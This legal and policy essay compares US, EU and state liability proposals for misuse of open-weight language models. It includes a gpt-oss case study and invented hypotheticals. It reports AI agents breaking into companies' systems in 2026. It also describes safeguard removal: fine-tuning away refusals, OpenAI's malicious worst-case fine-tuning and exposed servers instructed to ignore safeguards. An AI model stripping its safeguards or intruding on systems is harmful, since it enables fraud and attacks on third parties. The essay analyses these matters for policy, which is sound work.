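The AI LEAD Act's defence for substantial modification gives an open-weight developer much less protection than it seems to. Suppose a company publishes a language model that refuses to write phishing emails. Someone trains the refusals away and uploads the result, and a fraudster uses it. People do this so often that the company could have foreseen it, so the change is probably not a substantial modification under the bill. Even if it were, the company would have to show that the change alone caused the harm, although the original model supplied the ability to write persuasive emails. The defence also does not apply to claims about careless design. In *Vita-Mix*,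 Judge Bryson would ordinarily have excused a manufacturer whose customers removed the screws, but under the AI LEAD Act the manufacturer could be liable just because it foresaw that they would.

The definition also creates a gap in the uploader's liability. A deployer who makes a substantial modification is liable as a developer, but a change that everyone expected does not count as one. A court could still hold the uploader liable as someone who produces an AI system, or for intentionally using the original model contrary to its intended use. Developers would therefore have good reason to state their models' intended uses. If a developer did not, a court would infer them from its target market and how it distributed the model.

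Other parts of the bill would affect open-weight models in particular:

- If a court cannot reach the developer, or the developer is insolvent, a deployer can be liable in its place. An American company that built an app on a Chinese model might have to pay for the model's defects and then try to recover the money in China.
- A contract or set of terms cannot unreasonably limit the developer's liability. Standard open-source licences disclaim practically all of it.
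- A foreign developer must appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there.

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also apply to lawsuits over harm and conduct that came before it became law. This would be unfair to an open-weight developer that could not change or recall a file it published in 2024. The unfairness is limited, because a court deciding a design claim would consider what alternatives were reasonable when the developer released the model.

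### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts therefore do not have to identify an alternative design, though a cheap precaution that rivals take would affect the safety people are entitled to expect.

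The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would rarely help a developer whose model loses its refusals after fine-tuning, because that weakness is well known, even if there is no remedy for it.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only individuals can claim compensation. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a phishing victim who loses their savings would have to rely on another law. The AI LEAD Act would cover that loss.

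The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A university that posts an openly licensed model for research would probably be exempt. Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or demands personal data in return, unless the data is used only for limited purposes such as improving security. The directive does not specify whether it is also commercial for a cloud company to give away weights in the hope of selling computing time.

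The weights must also count as free and open-source software. The directive's introductory text describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. A licence that forbids some uses does not fit that description well, and neither does a release without the training code. A developer that adds restrictions to discourage misuse could therefore lose the exemption.

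Under the directive, a business that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for the product's defects, including those that came from the model. It cannot pass the claim back to a volunteer developer whom the directive does not cover. When a phone app uses such a model, liability therefore often falls on the app's operator.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. As under the AI LEAD Act, a change that the original developer foresaw may not count as substantial. But the developer can still escape liability by showing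 that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. The dispute would then be over whether easily removed refusals are themselves a defect.

The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and national legislatures must write it into law. Weights released before then remain under the 1985 rules.

### California: from a cost threshold to published plans

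California's SB 1047 would have set a much simpler test for when a modifier becomes responsible. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

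A person who fine-tuned one of these models would have taken over the developer's duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the fine-tuned version. The original developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care against, for example, a hobbyist spending $500 to remove the model's refusals.

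Both sides can apply a cost threshold before anything goes wrong, whereas a court would decide what was "reasonably anticipated" years later. But cost is a poor measure of danger, since removing safeguards is cheap and many expensive modifications are harmless. The SB 1047 threshold makes most sense as a way to keep responsibility with the party that had the money to test for misuse, rather than as an attempt to identify who had made the model dangerous.

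Open-source developers objected to being held responsible for variants of their models made by other people, and California's later laws have imposed lighter requirements on them. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, dropped the duty of reasonable care and, with it, the original developer's responsibility for cheaply made variants. Legislators also revised the state's law on collecting users' ages after volunteer projects objected to it.

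California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish reports on those models and disclose serious incidents. Larger developers must also publish their safety plans. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the other two states allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

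A developer can meet a requirement to publish a safety plan without being careful. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare and general plan. Illinois also requires outside audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. These requirements may still help victims indirectly, because a published risk assessment is evidence of what a developer knew before release.

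### The FRONTIER Act: duties that grow with the developer

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would bring much of the state approach into federal law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it supplies the text for one part of Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act.

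The bill covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone who develops one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. A developer is large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and had revenue above $50 million over three years. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, how they handle catastrophic risk.

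The revenue thresholds are suited to companies that sell access to their models. But a well-funded start-up that gives its weights away could spend billions and still earn too little to be required to have a safety plan or an audit.

The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Unlike a capability test, this comparison would weigh one enormous harm against millions of small benefits. It is a kind of safer-design test applied before an injury occurs. Bullock criticised the earlier draft for leaving unclear what would happen if a developer's precautions proved inadequate. The bill as introduced requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

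"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will materially contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster must also involve a model doing certain things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harm must come from a single incident, so many small frauds would not qualify even if their combined losses exceeded $1 billion.

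One exclusion covers information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. If a library book explains how to make a poison, a developer need not count the risk that its model will repeat the explanation. The exclusion would not apply if the only other source were a rival's open-weight model. This limit is sensible because developers could otherwise cite earlier reckless releases to excuse their own.

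The drafting leaves a way around the limit, though, because another part of the definition counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", with no exception for help available from other models. A developer could argue that a rival's published model has already made the help public. The phrase "substantially similar form" could also cause disputes, because a model can gather scattered facts and correct a novice's mistakes, and a library book doesn't offer that kind of help.

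Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer can leave a cyberattack out of its assessment if the hackers used its model only to translate their ransom notes, but not if the model found the flaw they exploited. Fine-tuned variants fit this exclusion poorly, because fine-tuning changes the model's own weights and need not combine them with other software, though an adapter file might count as such.

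These exclusions determine which risks a developer must assess and are not defences to a victim's lawsuit. Federal and state attorneys general enforce the reporting duties and can seek up to $1 million per day for each violation.

### Whether a hobbyist could become a frontier developer

The FRONTIER Act expressly defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so releasing weights counts as deployment. The original developer therefore has to consider foreseeable fine-tuning before release. If the developer has already offered the model as a hosted service, publishing the weights can be a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. In the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, "substantial modification" describes a change by someone else that may relieve the developer of responsibility.

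The bill is less clear about people who modify a model. The operations counted toward the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold include the original training and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This is probably meant to stop a company from splitting one large training run into several small ones. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a published frontier model at home, however, the variant is the product of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly all of them the original developer's. If those operations count, the hobbyist has trained a frontier model and must publish a report before sharing it.

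The earlier draft would have exempted hobbyists because it applied only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The introduced bill uses that threshold only to identify large developers. A more natural reading is that people are responsible for the computing they do themselves. Congress should add a sentence to settle the matter, because a volunteer cannot risk a penalty of $1 million a day on which of the two readings a court adopts.

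The earlier draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It exempted generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, but it might have blocked a state law written to make developers liable for how they train or test models. Bullock thought the preemption clause was too broad and opposed passing it in that form, although he considered the rest of the draft the best federal proposal so far.

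### Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

In the autumn of 2026, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader "duty of care" for the developers of the most advanced models, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

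Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would make a safer-design test enforceable before anyone is harmed. The power to block a release would matter most for open-weight models.

The talks moved more slowly than some had expected. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework.

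In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety plans, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and let states adopt stronger rules. An emergency order would come too late to affect copies of an open-weight model on private computers.

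Critics say that the SAFE AI Act would make a developer responsible for later fine-tuned versions of its model. In November the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's wording, so there was no statutory text to check the claim against. Whether the critics are right will depend on details that also cause problems in the other bills, particularly how the act defines a developer and whether a variant counts as a new model.

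### Agents that cause harm, and a bill that protects developers

Lawmakers made narrower proposals in response to several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside companies' systems. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A week later, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them.

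The White House also supports the idea. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

These proposals fit hosted agents better than published weights. A company whose hosted agent breaks into someone else's network built the agent, ran it and could have stopped it. An open-weight model becomes an agent only when someone connects it to tools and gives it a task. A rule that held the weights' developer liable for every agent built on them would cover software the developer had never seen, so the definitions of "developer" and "operator" matter a great deal.

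Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would instead protect developers from civil suits over errors that arise when learned professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI products in their work. According to the text on congress.wiki, the protection would not block state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside that professional use. The bill would help the developer of an open-weight medical model if a doctor relied on a wrong answer, but not if a criminal used the model to design a poison. Even this bill, the most favourable to developers, is therefore much narrower than the 1984 copyright rule.

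### The proposals and the four tests

None of these proposals would excuse a developer merely because its model is capable of substantial lawful use, and none depends on the share of use that is harmful. Legislators had little need to write an inducement test, because people who deliberately help a criminal can already be liable for aiding and abetting. Most of the proposals rely on safer design, process duties or both.

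| Proposal | Closest test | What it would require or allow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Safer design | Suits over careless design, and strict liability for dangerous defects | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Safer design | A duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Safer design, judged by the safety people can expect | Suits over injury, property damage and lost data | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
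| California SB 1047 | Safer design | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None (process duties) | Safety plans and reports | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Process duties, plus safer design for the largest developers | Reports, audits and independent verification | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | Safer design | Design against catastrophic risks, and a possible power to block releases | No agreed bill as of the September reports |
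| SAFE AI Act | None (process duties) | Safety plans, incident reports and emergency orders | Outline published in November 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Unclear | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in the Senate by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Unclear | Easier suits by people whom agents harm | House draft from October 2026 |
| RISE Act | None (partial immunity) | Protection when professionals use AI products | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

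## One general-purpose release judged by each test

The four tests can give different results for the same model. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful example because the company published unusually detailed safety research with it. Its two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, read and write only text, and anyone has been able to download them since 5 August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion weights and runs on one data-centre chip. The smaller can run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

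gpt-oss passes the capability test easily and, on the public evidence, passes the inducement test too. It does well under most versions of the safer-design test but would fail one that treated hosting as a reasonable precaution. Nobody has the figures needed to apply the usage-mix test.

### Capability: a short inquiry

Under the 1984 rule, a court needs evidence of realistic lawful uses, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains plenty. The larger model solved 62.4 per cent of the problems in a test built from real software faults. It averaged 81.3 per cent on exam questions in 14 languages and nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models, on a test of health conversations. A clinic that cannot send patients' records to an outside company could run gpt-oss on its own machines.

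Because the inquiry ends there, the court would have no reason to look at OpenAI's safety testing, and OpenAI would have won even if it had done none.

The capability test would probably also protect a more worrying model. To learn what attackers could achieve, OpenAI trained an unpublished version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology relevant to weapons. Most of the tasks OpenAI used to measure that ability were harmless in themselves, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Legitimate laboratories need help finding such mistakes too, so even this version would have a substantial lawful use.

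### OpenAI's worst-case assessment

The safer-design test requires much more evidence. A court would have to ask which precautions were available in August 2025, how much harm they would have prevented and what lawful users would have lost.

One available precaution was to test what the model could do after someone altered it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused a request, and trained further versions to be good at biology or hacking.

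They then compared these versions with o3 and three Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It generally did better than the Chinese models, but on most of the tests at least one of them already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish.

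Extra training in hacking made little difference. No version could complete any of five simulated network intrusions without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and OpenAI relied partly on their results when it decided to release the model.

The comparison with the Chinese models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training but tested the others as published, which probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and they did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might do better.

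Judging a release by how much it adds to what is already public has a bigger problem. If every developer has to show only that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. Open-weight models have also improved quickly since then, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed, so the reassuring results for gpt-oss are little evidence about the risk of newer models.

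OpenAI also asked the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. A plaintiff's lawyer would start with those three, but a company that discloses such rejections is in a better position than one that never asked for a review.

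Few competitors reported doing as much. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading developers. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model for harm. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, so this finding helps OpenAI and could hurt the other nine.

OpenAI's own safety advisers still made the final judgement about the risk. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading American developers regularly publish open-weight models, only after independent risk evaluations. In return, the developers would get protection from antitrust law, but not from claims over misuse.

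### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

Some researchers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous material, because people can remove safeguards added after training.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used keywords to find suspect documents and, in one version, a small model to check some of them and keep the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

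The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to teach it to them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

A court could not simply apply those impressive results to gpt-oss-120b, which is about 17 times as large as the models tested. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each example and so might need stricter filtering. The experiment also relied on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

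Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied, such as a pasted scientific paper. This weakness is less serious than it sounds, because someone who already has the right paper needs less help from the model. A well-funded attacker could also train the model for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle would be finding good training material, because the computing is relatively cheap.

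The phrase "no loss in unrelated abilities" may understate the effect on lawful users. The researchers tested whether the filtered models still understood ordinary biology, but they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the removed material. The filtered models might therefore be less useful to virologists in ways the experiment did not measure. That loss would count under the safer-design test, although it would probably be small compared with the harm from a biological weapon.

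OpenAI had also filtered its data, removing some hazardous material and using only about half as much of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model for which OpenAI had not cut those datasets, and found no substantial effect on gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. This does not refute the other experiment, because a model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset, and the two models also differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter may matter a lot, and complain that developers often do not disclose how much they removed.

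It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not using the stricter method, because *Deep Ignorance* appeared in the same month as gpt-oss. A developer that starts training a large model in late 2026 does not have that excuse. It would have a better excuse for not filtering out hacking material, since researchers still do not know whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computer systems without also removing the ability to defend them.

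### Fraud, refusals and hosting

A person harmed by gpt-oss is much more likely to be a victim of fraud than of a biological attack, and filtering offers little protection against fraud. A model needs no secret knowledge to write a persuasive email. Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a phishing email can look identical to an innocent one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

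OpenAI therefore had to rely on refusals. It reported that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 69.2 per cent of the time in a deliberately difficult set of test conversations about non-violent wrongdoing. A fraud victim would emphasise the 30.8 per cent of answers that were unsafe. OpenAI could reply that o4-mini scored 65.8 per cent on the same test and GPT-4o, an older hosted model, scored 57.3 per cent.

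That is a good answer to an accusation that OpenAI trained the refusals carelessly, but a poor one to a complaint about publishing the weights, because OpenAI can place further protections around its hosted models. Better refusals would also have stopped only the fraudsters who did not bother to remove them or find a variant without them.

Keeping the model on OpenAI's servers would have prevented more fraud and let the company correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But if a court treats hosting as a reasonable precaution, OpenAI loses no matter how carefully it tested the open-weight model.

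A less drastic precaution would be to host a model for a few months, watch how people misuse it and then decide whether to publish the weights. None of the ten developers reported doing this for safety reasons. Lawful users would lose little except time, so this is easier to defend than a permanent requirement to host. But a fraud victim would have difficulty proving that it would have made a difference, because fraudsters could avoid misusing the model during the trial or wait for the weights.

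### What people use open-weight models for

To apply the usage-mix test, a court would need to know what share of gpt-oss use is harmful. The largest public study of open-weight models in use does not provide that figure.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. Role-play, which includes interactive stories and games, accounted for about 52 per cent of open-weight tokens, and programming for 15 to 20 per cent.

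These categories show what a request was about, but not whether it was harmful. A request for a fraudulent invoice might well count as business writing, and the role-play category also included adult material. OpenRouter classified about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Users got a discount if they let OpenRouter analyse their prompts, but they could refuse, and anyone planning a crime had a good reason to refuse. Counting tokens also gives extra weight to programmers, whose requests tend to be much longer than other people's.

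Neither the study nor OpenRouter's rankings cover people who run models on their own computers, which Aubakirova and colleagues say is especially common with small models. Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face recorded more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, but that figure doesn't show why people downloaded the model.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* provides rare evidence of private use. The security firm and another company, Censys, studied Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own machines. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet, often without a password. In 293 days of scanning, the researchers found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries.

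At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1 per cent, used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. But the researchers could see the instructions on only a quarter of the machines, and 7.5 per cent of those instructions enabled harmful activity, according to The Biggish's *175,000 open-source AI deployments exposed globally*. Reuters reported that these activities included hacking, harassment, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

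A lawyer could therefore cite either 0.1 or 7.5 per cent from the same research. Neither figure measures actual misuse, because instructions that permit fraud do not show that anyone committed it. The sample also consists only of people who left their machines exposed, so it leaves out careful users, whether criminals or hospitals.

Summaries of the SentinelLABS research have made it sound more conclusive than it is. An AI-generated entry in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) describes hackers as exploiting thousands of models for crime. SentinelLABS counted exposed machines, recorded their settings, and mostly described what attackers could do with them.

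The evidence is too poor for either a victim or OpenAI to prove whether most use of gpt-oss is harmful, so the result of a usage-mix test would depend largely on which side had the burden of proof.

### A hypothetical: counting users, uses and damage

Better data would not settle the matter, because the harmful share depends on what a court counts. Suppose 10 million people use a model like gpt-oss, including everyone who uses a variant of it, and 10,000 of them (0.1 per cent) misuse it. One variant, made for writing scam messages, has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 misuse it. The remaining assumptions are also invented:

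- Each lawful user makes 100 uses a year, and each use is worth $1.
- Each misuser makes 1,000 harmful uses a year, because scams are easy to automate.
- The 100 worst misusers cause $1 million of damage each, and all of them work from the original model. The other 9,900 cause $1,000 each.

In a year there are 999 million lawful uses and 10 million harmful ones. The lawful uses are worth $999 million and the damage comes to $109.9 million, about 91 per cent of it from just 100 people. To express the damage as a share, a court could divide it by the damage and the benefit together:

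*D* / (*D* + *B*) = 109.9 / (109.9 + 999) ≈ 9.9 per cent,

where *D* is the total damage and *B* the total benefit. The three ways of counting then give these results:

| What the court counts | All users | Without the scam variant | Scam variant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who misuse the model | 0.1% | 0.02% | 80% |
| Uses that are harmful | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Damage as a share of damage plus benefit | 9.9% | 9.3% | 98% |

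The harmful share for all users is about 100 times as large if the court counts damage instead of people. The share by damage could easily be higher. If each of the 100 worst misusers caused $10 million of damage, the total damage would slightly exceed the benefit, even though 99.9 per cent of users would still be law-abiding.

Whether a court counts users or uses could also decide a case about the variant. Lawful users make up 20 per cent of the variant's users but only about 2 per cent of its uses. The variant would pass Justice Breyer's 10 per cent standard in *Grokster* if the court counted users, but fail if it counted uses.

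Leaving the variant out removes four-fifths of the misusers but only 7 per cent of the damage, because the 100 worst offenders do not use it. If they all did, the figures for users and uses would stay the same, but the variant would account for 98 per cent of the damage. A court therefore could not tell from the number of people who misused each version which one accounted for more of the damage.

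### What the model card and usage policy prove

The inducement test depends on evidence that is much easier to find. OpenAI's model card presents gpt-oss as a tool for programming, research and health information. It also warns businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. It does not invite anyone to commit fraud or any other crime.

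A plaintiff could point out that OpenAI expected attackers to retrain the model and described the freedom to modify open models as one of their most useful properties. But expecting misuse is not the same as encouraging it. The company also published the model's hacking scores, but in a discussion of risk that stressed the model's limits.

Still, a company writes its public model card knowing that lawyers may read it. A lawsuit might uncover more damaging internal messages, as in *Grokster*, but none has become public, so an inducement claim would have little support at present.

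OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, and added a separate usage policy. The policy is only weak evidence against inducement, because a developer that secretly welcomed fraudsters could publish the same one just as easily. The money and effort OpenAI spent training gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests are stronger evidence.

The policy would also be hard to enforce. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights, so OpenAI might have to rely on contract law. But Henderson and Lemley point out that some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a hobbyist strips the refusals from gpt-oss and posts the result, a fraudster who downloads it may have no contract with OpenAI.

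Developers had barely tried to enforce such terms when Henderson and Lemley were writing in 2024. Some had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order. People were openly using Stable Diffusion to make fake nudes despite licence terms that would forbid it. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that used altered open models for this purpose.

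That record does not show that developers wanted the misuse. OpenAI cannot see what people do with gpt-oss on their own computers, so its failure to sue them proves nothing about its intentions. Ignoring a popular variant that someone was openly advertising to fraudsters would be slightly more revealing.

The inducement test judges people who upload a variant by their own statements. Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. An uploader who recommends one of them for scams would fail the test, regardless of OpenAI's policy. An uploader who posted the scam variant from the hypothetical without any description might pass, even if 80 per cent of its users misused it.

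## What each test does to developers and to misuse

Most developers will never face a trial over misuse, but many will ask their lawyers what a court would do and plan their releases accordingly. A liability rule can therefore reduce misuse even if no victim ever wins a case, but it can also discourage a developer from publishing a useful model.

### When it makes sense to hold the supplier liable

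Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, use the example of whether a photocopier manufacturer should have to compensate authors for unauthorised copies that its customers make. The economic case for making the manufacturer pay is strongest when the customers are hard to find or have no money, and the manufacturer could cheaply prevent much of the copying. But liability would lead the manufacturer to raise its prices or sell fewer machines, which would hurt people who only copy their own letters.

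Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies similar reasoning to AI. A developer gains from releasing a risky model, while strangers bear much of the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability's main advantage is that it addresses this problem directly.

When a developer gives its weights away, other people receive most of the benefit. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan considers these "externalized benefits" alongside liability for misuse. A developer that pays for the harm but earns nothing from hospitals that use its model may decide not to release it, even if the model would do far more good than harm.

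### A hypothetical: one filter under each test

A developer that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the liability it avoids:

*C* < *L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>,

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *L*<sub>0</sub> the liability the developer expects without it, and *L*<sub>1</sub> the liability it expects with it.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a general-purpose model. All the figures are invented:

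- Without further precautions, people will misuse the model a million times and cause $50 million of harm.
- Filtering the training data would cost $5 million and prevent 60 per cent of the misuse, leaving $20 million of harm.
- When the law makes the developer liable for some harm, victims recover 40 per cent of it on average, because many cannot prove which model the criminal used.

The filter is a good investment for society, because it prevents $30 million of harm for $5 million.

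Under the capability test, the developer expects to pay nothing whether or not it installs the filter, because the model has substantial lawful uses. It might still install the filter out of conscience or to protect its reputation, but the test gives it no legal reason to.

If the developer had planned a marketing campaign that hinted at criminal uses and would bring in $3 million of business, the inducement test would lead it to drop the campaign, because it would now expect to pay victims $20 million. Misuse might fall slightly because fewer criminals would hear about the model. Without the campaign, though, the developer would again have no legal reason to pay for the filter.

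Suppose the usage-mix test makes a developer liable if more than 10 per cent of uses are harmful, and the model has 7 million lawful uses. The harmful share is then 12.5 per cent. The filter would reduce it to 5.4 per cent, but the developer could instead spend $1 million promoting the model to schools. If that added 3 million lawful uses, the harmful share would fall to 9.1 per cent and the developer would escape liability. The schools would benefit, but the victims would still suffer $50 million of harm.

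The usage-mix test can also penalise a developer for other people's choices. If lawful users move to a better model while criminals keep using the old one, the harmful share of the old model's use rises even if the amount of harm stays the same. The developer could become liable for a file it published years ago and cannot change.

Under the safer-design test, the developer is liable only for harm that a reasonable precaution would have prevented. It expects to pay $12 million (40 per cent of $30 million) if it omits the filter and nothing if it installs it, so it installs the filter.

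The developer would also install the filter under strict liability, where it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The filter would again save it $12 million, by reducing its expected liability from $20 million to $8 million. But it would still have to pay the remaining $8 million, so publishing would cost it $13 million in all. If it expected to gain only $10 million from the release, it would keep the weights private.

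| Rule | Expected liability without the filter | Expected liability with the filter | What the developer does | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | $0 | $0 | Skips the filter | $50 million |
| Inducement test, after dropping the campaign | $0 | $0 | Skips the filter | $50 million or slightly less |
| Usage-mix test | $20 million | $0 | Spends $1 million on attracting lawful users | $50 million |
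| Safer-design test | $12 million | $0 | Installs the filter | $20 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $8 million | Installs the filter or does not publish | $20 million, or none from this model |

A post from the Institute for Law & AI illustrates the difference between the last two rules with a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether it was reasonable to drive an SUV instead of a lighter car. The post predicts that courts would also ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability would make the company consider that second question itself, because it would pay for the harm even if it had followed those practices. This is an advantage if nobody should publish the model, but a disadvantage if the model's benefits go mostly to people outside the company.

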